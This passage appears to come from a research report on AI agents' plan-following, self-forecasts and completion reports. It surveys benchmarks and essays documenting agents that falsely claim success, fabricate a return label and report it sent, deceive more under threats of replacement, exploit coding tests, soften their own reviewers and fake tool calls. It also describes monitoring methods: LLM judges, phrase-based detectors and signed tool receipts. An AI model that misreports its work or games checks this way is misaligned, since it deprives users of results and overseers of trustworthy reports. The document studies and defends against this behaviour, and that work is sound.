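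Even a sensible change to a plan can mislead a user who relied on the step the agent dropped. Suppose a manager approves the refund plan because it includes a check of the returns log. The agent finds that the log is slow to load and pays the refund without checking the log. The manager believes the agent has confirmed the return, so she may not check it herself.

The agent could avoid misleading the manager by announcing a revised plan before it acts. Oota and colleagues separately measure how much of a plan the agent completes, and they tell the LLM judge to compare the agent's actions with the latest plan if the agent has explicitly revised it. This is fair to an agent that adapts. But an agent that rewrites its plan just before every action will always match its latest plan, and the manager will have learned nothing from the original declaration.

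The shop can close the loophole by deciding in advance which changes need approval. These might include changes to the amount, the recipient or any check that protects the shop or the customer. The agent could make other changes without approval, as long as it announced them. Requiring approval for every change would be slower, and a manager who has to approve fifty trivial changes a day will probably stop reading them.

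Showing that agents lie about their plans takes more than low rates of plan-following. A tester would need evidence that the agent was already going to do something else when it declared the plan, such as reasoning that describes a different one. Most of the departures described so far have a simpler possible explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan may lose influence as error messages and file contents fill the model's context, the text it works from. Their finding that reminders reduced violations fits this explanation, since a reminder should have little effect on an agent that never intended to follow the plan.

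### Scoring predictions

A single run is weak evidence about a forecast, just as it is about a plan. Over many runs, we can compare the agent's stated probabilities of success with how often it succeeds. An agent is well calibrated if the two agree. For example, it should complete about 70 percent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 percent chance of success.

The Brier score measures the error in such forecasts. For *N* forecasts, where *pᵢ* is the stated probability and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

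Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose an agent predicts a 90 percent chance of success on every task but completes only 60 percent of them. Each success scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each failure scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The agent's average score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it had predicted 60 percent every time, its average would have been 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

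More generally, an agent that always states the probability *p* and succeeds at the rate *q* has an expected score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The agent's statement affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. An agent can therefore expect its best score when it states its real estimate, so the Brier score is useful for rewarding honest forecasts. In the example, overconfidence adds 0.09 to the score, and the other 0.24 remains because the agent gives the same forecast for every task.

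An agent can reduce that remaining error only by distinguishing the tasks it is more likely to complete from those it is less likely to complete. Suppose it gives itself a 90 percent chance of success on half its tasks and 30 percent on the other half, and both rates prove correct. It still succeeds on 60 percent overall, but its Brier score falls to 0.15. Both this agent and one that always says 60 percent are perfectly calibrated, but this one is much more useful to the shop, which can send the harder refunds to a person.

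That arrangement fails when the agent is overconfident. Suppose a failed refund costs the shop $20 to fix and having a person handle the refund costs $3. If the agent claims a 90 percent chance of success, the shop calculates an expected cost of $2 and lets the agent proceed. If the real chance is 60 percent, the expected cost is $8, and the shop should have used a person.

An agent's forecasts of its own success have another weakness, because the agent can influence the result. An agent that gives itself a 0% chance of success and then doesn't attempt the task gets a perfect Brier score of 0. Testers should therefore always report the success rate with the score and be cautious about training an agent on the score alone.

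A tester also needs enough tasks. Twenty are usually enough to distinguish a success rate of 60 percent from a claimed 90 percent. Distinguishing 60 percent from a claimed 65 percent takes nearly 400 tasks for the difference to be twice the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate varies by chance.

### Recognizing a plan that cannot work

When an agent offers a plan, it implies that the plan could work, which is a crude forecast even without a stated probability. Sun and colleagues tested such forecasts with 400 impossible tasks, made by changing each of 100 solvable tasks in four ways: adding contradictory requirements, leaving out necessary information, removing a necessary tool or making a necessary image unavailable. The right response was to decline. The table shows how often, in percent, five of the 12 models tested declined.

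| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Unavailable image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

All five models were fairly good at noticing contradictions, which appear in the text of the request. Most had more trouble noticing that something was missing. When a necessary tool was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 16 percent of the time. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it promised a card refund when it had no tool to issue one.

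These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Refusal rates also need to be considered alongside results on solvable tasks, because a model that refused every task would score 100 percent in every column.

Models plan better when they can see results as they go, which is another sign that their foresight is limited. Sun and colleagues asked models either for a complete plan in advance or for the next one to three actions in a task already under way. GPT-4o produced a correct complete plan in 20 percent of cases and correct next actions in 58 percent. GPT-5's figures were 75 and 77 percent. The two sets contained different tasks, but a gap remained when the researchers compared them on the same 300 underlying tasks. Some gap is inevitable because a complete plan has more places to go wrong. Within the tasks already under way, every model did worse when asked for three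 actions instead of one, because it had to choose the second and third without seeing the result of the first.

Irrelevant tools made planning ahead even harder. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's accuracy on complete plans fell from 77 to 55 percent, while its accuracy on next actions fell only from 85 to 79 percent.

Oota and colleagues tested another kind of foresight, whether a model can choose the type of plan that will suit a task. They compared each model's choices with the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. If DeepSeek was matching hierarchical plans to the ALFWorld household tasks that needed them, shuffling should have lowered its success rate. The rate was 72.1 percent with its own choices and 74.5 percent with the shuffled ones. No model's own choices did reliably better than the shuffled ones on any benchmark.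 Letting DeepSeek reason longer before choosing lowered its ALFWorld success rate to 65.6 percent.

However, the models may have had little to foresee, because most of the apparent advantage of matching plans to tasks came from having more attempts. Trying all four types of plan on a task solved more tasks than using the best single type once, but repeating the best type three times solved nearly as many, and sometimes more.

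### Research ideas before and after execution

People who review a plan before anyone carries it out are also making predictions. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how accurate such judgments are for research ideas. In an earlier study by the same group, experts rated ideas from an AI agent as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as coding, safety and bias.

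The new study recruited 43 researchers, of whom 19 carried out human ideas and 24 carried out AI ideas. Each chose preferred topics, and the organizers then randomly assigned an idea from those topics so that participants couldn't pick the most promising ones. The organizers didn't reveal whether the idea came from a person or the AI.

They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper and submitted the code. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from, and each project received four or five reviews. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after execution.

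| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower afterwards. The study's main result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. The evidence that the human ideas turned out better is weaker. When Si and colleagues treated each idea as one observation, none of the differences after execution was statistically significant. Some were significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but that test overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project are not independent.

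The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, some reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see the results and problems such as missing comparisons and high computing costs. They had rarely mentioned these problems when reviewing the proposals.

The AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more when Si and colleagues excluded six AI ideas that participants might have made worse. These six had proposed evaluations by people, which the participants replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. One had won praise for its planned study with native speakers, and a reviewer later criticized the project for lacking human evaluation.

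Participants spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ideas, so they may also have worked less hard on the AI ideas. But the reviewers gave both groups of projects nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

The study shows that human experts overrated the AI agent's ideas when they had only the written proposals. It doesn't show that the agent made false predictions, because the scores before execution came from the experts. The scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the proposals did little to help reviewers pick the ideas that would do best. The study covered only 43 projects, all on prompting, and its AI ideas came from one older model, so we can't say how large the gap would be in another field or with a newer model.

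### Do better plans on paper give better results?

Oota and colleagues found almost no relationship between how good a plan looked and whether the agent succeeded. An LLM judge scored each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcome, and the correlation between this score and success was never stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek's unenforced plans averaged 2.84 and led to success on 48 percent of tasks. Its search plans averaged 2.53 but led to success on 91 percent of tasks in the runs that the judge scored.

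Plan quality may still matter. Nearly all the average scores fell between 2.4 and 2.9, and when most plans look good, small differences between them can't explain much. A gross error, such as leaving the refund out of a refund plan, could affect the outcome.

Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test by improving plans and then carrying them out. Three models each attempted 200 tasks from τ²-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, another test of tool use. A model first wrote a plan and carried it out. In a separate condition, Gemini 3 Pro criticized the same plan, the model revised it once, and the model carried out the revised version. These are the results on τ²-bench, where the reward is the benchmark's score for the finished task:

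| Model | Correct plans, before and after revision | Average reward, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

The share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, but the average reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. On ToolSandbox, which scores how closely the agent's actions match a reference, the gains were 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100. With 200 tasks per comparison, a gain of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The consistency of the results is more persuasive, since all six comparisons showed gains.

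The gain on paper may be inflated, because the critic pointed out the same kinds of error that the graders counted. The critic was also told not to leak answers, which suggests that it had information a shop's reviewer would lack. If so, even the modest gain in results could be more than a shop should expect.

Several things could explain why the plans improved much more than the results did. The agent may not have followed the revised plan. It may have succeeded with the original plan by correcting mistakes as tool results came in, so the revision fixed a flaw that would have done no harm. And some failures have nothing to do with the plan, as when the refund agent plans every step correctly and then types the wrong order number.

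## Do agents' reports of finished work match what happened?

The customer won't get her money if the refund agent types the wrong order number, however good the plan was. If the agent then says the refund failed, a person can fix it the same day. But if it says the money is on its way, the shop closes the ticket and nobody looks for the mistake while the customer waits.

### Two checks on the same report

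A checker can compare an agent's report with the final state to find false success, or with the transcript to find overclaiming. A report can pass one check and fail the other. To check the final state, someone has to specify the correct result, which benchmark designers do in advance but a shop can't easily do for every live request. The shop has a transcript for every request, so it can always check whether the agent did the work it described, but the transcript doesn't always show whether the customer was paid.

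### False success in customer service

In June 2026, Advani published a study of 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The benchmark had compared each run with its target result, and 1,730 runs had failed. A program then sorted the failed runs by the agent's closing message. It counted messages with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" as claims of success, and those with phrases such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" as honest failures. It classed messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous.

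The program labeled 616 cases as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. Human reviewers agreed with its labels for 91.5 percent of a sample of 200 cases that excluded the ambiguous ones.

The method may count some true statements as false successes. If an agent cancels the wrong reservation and says that the reservation "has been cancelled", the statement is true, but it would count as a false success because the run failed and the message contains a success phrase. τ-bench's known faults could have a similar effect, since an agent that did the right thing would fail if the answer key was wrong.

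Models differed widely in how often they claimed success after failing. GPT-5.2 did so in 13 percent of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly 30 to 35 percent, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 percent. Qwen writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that in these runs it typically argued that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

### How many completion claims are false?

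These percentages describe failed runs, but a customer who reads "your refund has been processed" doesn't know whether her run failed, so she needs to know how often such claims are false. Advani's runs included 8,146 real successes. If the agents reported all of them as complete, they made 8,762 completion claims, of which 616, or about 7 percent, were false. The table applies the same calculation to each domain.

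| Domain | Real successes | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 8,146 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

The overall figure would be nearly 11 percent if all the ambiguous messages were also false claims. It would also rise if agents had not claimed some of their successes.

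The customer's risk depends on both how often the agent fails and how it reports failure. Agents in Advani's runs succeeded 82 percent of the time. If they had succeeded on only 30 percent of tasks and claimed success in the same 36 percent of their failures, 46 percent of their completion claims would have been false. A customer who gives the agent harder work should expect its reports to become less reliable, even if the agent is no more likely to claim success when it fails.

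Advani's second set of runs comes close to this situation. AppWorld agents record their own status, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani studied 1,879 failed runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are much older than the τ²-bench models. The agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of these runs, or 76 percent. Advani left out runs with no recorded status and two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished. Across failed and successful runs, the two remaining designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, so about 71 percent of those claims were false.

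In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer operates the phone and can see whether it works. This could explain the low telecom rate in two ways. Agents might be more honest because someone can check what they say, or they might make fewer false claims simply because the customer can tell them that the phone still isn't working. The rate comes from a single domain with only 15 false successes, and Advani doesn't claim that checking caused it. To separate the two effects, a tester could tell some agents that the customer will check the result, but not let the customer say what she finds.

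### Claims to have reviewed everything

*OverclaimBench*, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, checks agents' reports against the transcript. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job involved 100 to 519 files, which all fit within the models' context windows. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, leaving 1,140 runs.

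A program counted a file as touched if the tool results contained at least one line that occurs only in that file. An LLM judge then received the agent's report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, and decided whether the report disclosed any gap.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. The table shows results for some of the models, as percentages of all their runs.

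| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews and would probably be lower for a simple task such as refunding a customer for a kettle.

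The test allows for selective reading, which can be legitimate. An experienced auditor would search for the risky files instead of reading every one. A file counts as touched if one of its lines appears in a search result, and an agent that skips files can avoid an unfavorable verdict by saying so. If it claims to have read every file when it hasn't, the claim is false even if reading them all would have been a waste of time.

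The objection is stronger against counting silence as misleading. An agent that searches selectively and lists the problems it found has said nothing false. If we count only explicit claims of a full review, the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report falls from 80.4 to 52.8 percent. For Grok 4.6 the share falls from 76 to 10 percent, while for Claude Opus 5 it stays at 59 percent. Since the prompts asked about scope, a reader might reasonably take silence to mean that the agent had covered everything, but silence is still weaker evidence against an agent than a false statement.

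Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, including a backup job that reports success when it fails. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their readers knew about the gap. These figures pool jobs of different difficulty, so they don't isolate the effect of skipping files. Many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the errors were hard to spot even for an agent that had read them.

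An agent can also open a file without checking its contents. When Smyth and colleagues gave an agent one faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The transcript confirms that the agent opened the file, but it can't show whether the agent compared each line with what it expected to find.

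In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six models to delegate parts of the job to subagents, which are other agents that the main agent directs. Delegation reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 percent, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. A user would still be better off with delegation, because misleading reports occurred in about 30 percent of runs with it and 46 percent of runs without it.

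### Finishing without reporting it

An agent can also complete a task and fail to report that it has. If the refund agent doesn't recognize that its payment went through, it may pay the customer again.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested whether agents' reports match what happened using VIGIL, a set of 1,000 tasks in simulated homes. In a typical task, the agent must find a lamp and turn it on. It sees only images from its own viewpoint, and no message tells it whether an action worked. It must send a final report, such as "success" or "off", before it runs out of steps. One VIGIL score measures whether the home ended up in the right state, and another also requires the agent to have reported that state correctly.

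Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the right state in 40.4 percent of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9 percent, but Doubao both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1 percent of tasks, compared with only 17.4 percent for InternVL. InternVL ran out of steps before sending a report in about two-thirds of its runs, and in about 200 of those it had already done what the task required. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the opposite problem and ended 70 percent of its runs with a false report.

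For the ten models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail, 65 to 88 percent of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agent may have misjudged what it saw, or it may use "success" as a default way to end a task, and Chen and colleagues can't tell which from its behavior. VIGIL is weaker evidence of dishonesty than OverclaimBench, where the tool results in the agent's context showed which files it had opened.

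Chen and colleagues reran the tasks with messages that told the agent when its path was blocked or an object was out of reach. The messages helped some models more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correctly reported completions rose by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported completions rose by less than one point. It seems to have sent no report in some of the runs that no longer ended with a false one.

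### Reports under pressure

In the tests described so far, the agent's only reason to mislead the user was the difficulty of the work. Two benchmarks from October 2026 add another.

Zhang and colleagues adapted 257 AppWorld tasks into 477 versions that put the agent under pressure, such as a broken tool, a notice from an apparent authority or a threat to the agent's future use. In one task, the agent has to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion, although its report was false.

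An LLM judge compared each report with what the agent had already seen and done. It looked for explicit falsehoods and for known problems that the agent omitted or described evasively. It did not count honest reports of failure as deceptive, and a later correction could resolve a misleading statement. The judge found no deception in the 472 Claude Opus 5 runs on which it reached a verdict. It judged 114 of 459 Gemini 3.1 Pro runs (25 percent) deceptive. For GPT-6 Astra, it judged 7 of 405 runs deceptive but reached no verdict on another 72, so the rate over all 477 runs could be anywhere from 1.5 to 16.6 percent.

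*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,532 pairs of tasks to measure how much pressure and other conditions increase deception, since some agents would mislead the user anyway. Both tasks in a pair contain the same facts and tools, but one adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. For example, the agent may learn that it could be replaced if it misses a deadline. The tasks involve reporting tool results, writing code, or keeping records accurate during a long process in which the facts change. The table shows the percentage of runs that an LLM judge considered deceptive, without and with the added condition.

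| Model | Tool results | Coding | Long process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |
| Average of nine models | 9.8 → 51.3 | 9.7 → 37.3 | 31.3 → 87.0 |

Every model was more deceptive with the added condition in all three kinds of task. A low deception rate in ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of the rate with an added condition. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3 percent of the ordinary long tasks and in almost all of those with an added condition. Adding more inducements could also reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues added further conditions to tasks that already contained an incentive, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59 to 19 percent because it refused more often, possibly because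 the heavier pressure seemed more suspicious.

The two benchmarks give very different results for Claude Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues found no deception even under pressure, while Xu and colleagues found it in 9 to 58 percent of runs without pressure. The tasks are different, and Xu and colleagues also count misleading actions, such as exploiting a coding test to make unfinished work look complete. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge the runs, while Xu and colleagues used Claude Fable 5. In a sample of 100 cases, Fable's verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts 97 percent of the time, and most disagreements arose because Fable was stricter about facts the agent had left out. Having both judges grade the same runs would show how much of the gap comes from the judging. Until someone does that, it would be a mistake to quote either figure as the model's general rate of deception.

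### Do agents pursue the appearance of success?

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that such behavior arises because current models tend to seek apparent success, sometimes at the expense of actual success. He thinks the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training rewards both, and the latter is easier to produce.

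His evidence comes mainly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects. For example, when he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. Agents tended to skip difficult parts whose absence was hard to notice. In their reports, they often gave long lists of what they had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and wrote little about what was missing.

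Greenblatt suspects that the models' behavior comes from a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning, rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. He says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, possibly because it had learned in training that running out was risky. That wouldn't explain why it failed to say that it had stopped early.

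Greenblatt acknowledges that this is one person's experience with unusually hard tasks. OverclaimBench supports his description of the behavior with more models and a fixed procedure, but it doesn't test his explanation. Smyth and colleagues point out that a model could also learn the wrong goal from tasks so easy that it always did the work it reported, because training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. An older model, o3, provides some evidence for Greenblatt's explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

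Developers now report the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding traffic. Both developers agree with Greenblatt that the behavior exists.

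Developers and researchers may still disagree about how serious the problem of false claims is. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well aligned than he expected from their system cards. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own metrics and internal experience. A developer that measures false claims on routine coding could find a low rate while a researcher with month-long projects sees them constantly, and both could be right.

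Greenblatt also gave about a 70 percent chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. He gave about a 45 percent chance that it would be almost completely eliminated. He expects it to last longer on work where human experts often disagree about quality. The year runs until April 2027, so it is too early to score these predictions. The high rates in OverclaimBench suggest that the problem was still common in models released since he wrote.

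### Can an LLM judge catch false reports?

The simplest way to monitor reports is to have an LLM judge read each transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on about 300 τ²-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

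The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Judges did no better when told to work through a checklist or when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. They seemed to rely on the agent's tone. They rated failed runs with confident closing messages as much more successful than failed runs in which the agent admitted failure.

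Advani also reports that judges did no better than chance on AppWorld, but this result is less informative. All the runs in that test had failed, and the AUROC measured whether judges rated the false successes as more suspicious than the honest failures. A perfect judge would have marked both groups as failures and so would also have scored about 0.5.

The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so newer models may do better. What the judge is asked may also matter. Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, while Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of untouched files and asked only whether the report disclosed the gap, a much easier task.

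Greenblatt also found that AI reviewers were more likely to miss cheating when they hadn't been told to look for it or what kind to look for. Even with those instructions, a persuasive write-up sometimes convinced them that the work was sound. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a gentler review. A team that uses an AI reviewer should therefore write the reviewer's instructions itself and ask about specific claims.

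### Detectors trained on past runs

Advani also trained simple statistical classifiers, such as logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each phrase, to recognize false successes from the words and phrases in past runs. On tasks left out of training, the classifiers had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85, well above the best judge's 0.64. They take about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

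People can use a detector like this to choose which reports to check first. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 completion claims, of which 70 are false. If the detector flags the 100 most suspicious, Advani's figures imply that about 50 of these will be false claims and the rest false alarms. The other 20 or so false claims won't be flagged.

Advani reports that when each flagged 10 percent of runs, the detector found 72 percent of false successes and the best judge found 13 percent. This comparison favors the detector, because the reported figures imply that about 7 percent of its test runs were false successes, compared with about 45 percent of the judge's. When 45 percent of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10 percent of runs can find at most 22 percent of the false successes. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on this proportion, and the detector's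 AUROC is still higher.

The detector's main weakness is that it learns the vocabulary of one domain. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the AUROC of logistic regression rose back to 0.83. A company would have to check the outcomes of a few hundred of its own runs before it could trust a detector, and do so again as models and their phrasing change. Detectors that use a model's internal activity instead of its words have separate problems, which belong in the discussion of hidden results.

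### Signed records of tool calls

Comparing an agent's claims with a reliable record of what it did can remove much of this guesswork. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the software that carries out each tool call also writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, a digital fingerprint of the input and output, the number of results and the time. The software signs it with a secret key that the model has no access to, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never took place.

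In its report, the agent labels each claim by its source and cites the relevant receipt. A program then checks the claims. If the agent says it found three emails from Alice, the program checks the number of results on the search receipt. If the agent says Alice seems worried, the program treats this as an inference and confirms only that the emails exist.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios, two-thirds of which contained an error he had inserted. The system caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6 percent of wrong counts and 91.3 percent of false claims to have found nothing. Errors that agents make on their own may be subtler than inserted ones. The system also relies on agents to label their claims, which they did 85 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the model. It treats a report without labels as unsupported.

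An ordinary log would be enough for many businesses, since the agent doesn't write the log of its own tool calls. A signature matters when someone could alter the log or add false entries. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

A receipt proves that a tool returned a result, but not that the result was correct, so a claim can match a valid receipt even if the bank has rejected the transfer. For important claims, the shop also needs to check whether the action took effect. For example, it could hold back the message "your refund has been processed" until a program has found the refund in the payment provider's records.

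### Asking the agent directly

Greenblatt found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied immediately that it had not. This check is very easy to try. The result also suggests that the agent had the information it needed to report the gap, although it may not have used it until asked.

He did not test this in a controlled study. The prompts in OverclaimBench already asked agents how they had scoped their reviews, yet most agents with incomplete reviews still gave misleading reports. A direct question afterwards may work better because the agent has to answer yes or no. But an agent that has misjudged the result, as some in VIGIL may have, will sincerely give the wrong answer.

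Asking an agent which steps of the refund procedure it skipped is more useful to a shop than asking whether it did everything, because a program can compare the list of skipped steps with the tool calls. If the agent's answers match the record over a few hundred requests, the shop has some reason to trust them on similar requests. If they don't, the shop has found this out with little effort.

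## Can a plan be tried first where failure does little harm?

The shop could learn how far to trust its refund agent by letting it handle a few hundred live requests, but the agent's mistakes would affect real customers. The shop could reduce the harm by running the agent on a copy of its systems or on a model's simulation of them. It could also limit the agent to steps that staff can undo, or give it only a small share of the requests. What the shop learns depends on how closely the trial resembles normal use.

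### Copies of the environment

A sandbox is an isolated set of computers and data where an agent can act without affecting anything that people rely on. The shop could copy its order database and returns log into one, and replace the payment provider with a program that accepts refund requests but moves no money. The agent could then repeatedly refund the wrong customer without anyone losing money.

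The trial predicts real results only if the copy responds as the real systems would and the test requests resemble the ones customers send. If the substitute payment program always returns "refund issued", the shop won't find out what the agent does when a bank rejects a transfer.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared trials of this kind with what happened after release. They took conversations users had with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at the rates in real traffic.

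When the rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the trials correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the trials were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the trials did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially.

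The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The trial predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the test environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A shop can do the same check by first running its current agent on the copy, with requests the agent has already handled. If the results don't match the original ones, the copy isn't ready to test a new agent.

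### Simulated environments

A copy is hard to build when the agent depends on systems the shop doesn't own, such as a bank's. A language model can stand in for them. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) calls this a language world model and describes its prediction as

*ô*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(· | *d*, *hₜ*, *aₜ*).

Here *d* is a description of the environment, *hₜ* is the history so far, *aₜ* is the agent's next action, and *ôₜ₊₁* is what the model predicts the agent will see. When the refund agent calls the payment tool, the model generates a reply the provider might have sent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a single model to simulate seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android phones and command lines.

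According to *False Prophets* (2026), world models are more flexible but less reliable than virtual machines, which run real software on a simulated computer. One difficulty is that an action, such as deleting a file, can change the environment without producing any informative output. The file is then gone from a virtual machine, but a language model simulating the environment has to keep track of the deletion. If the simulated payment provider loses track of a $40 refund, it may accept a second one that the real provider would have rejected.

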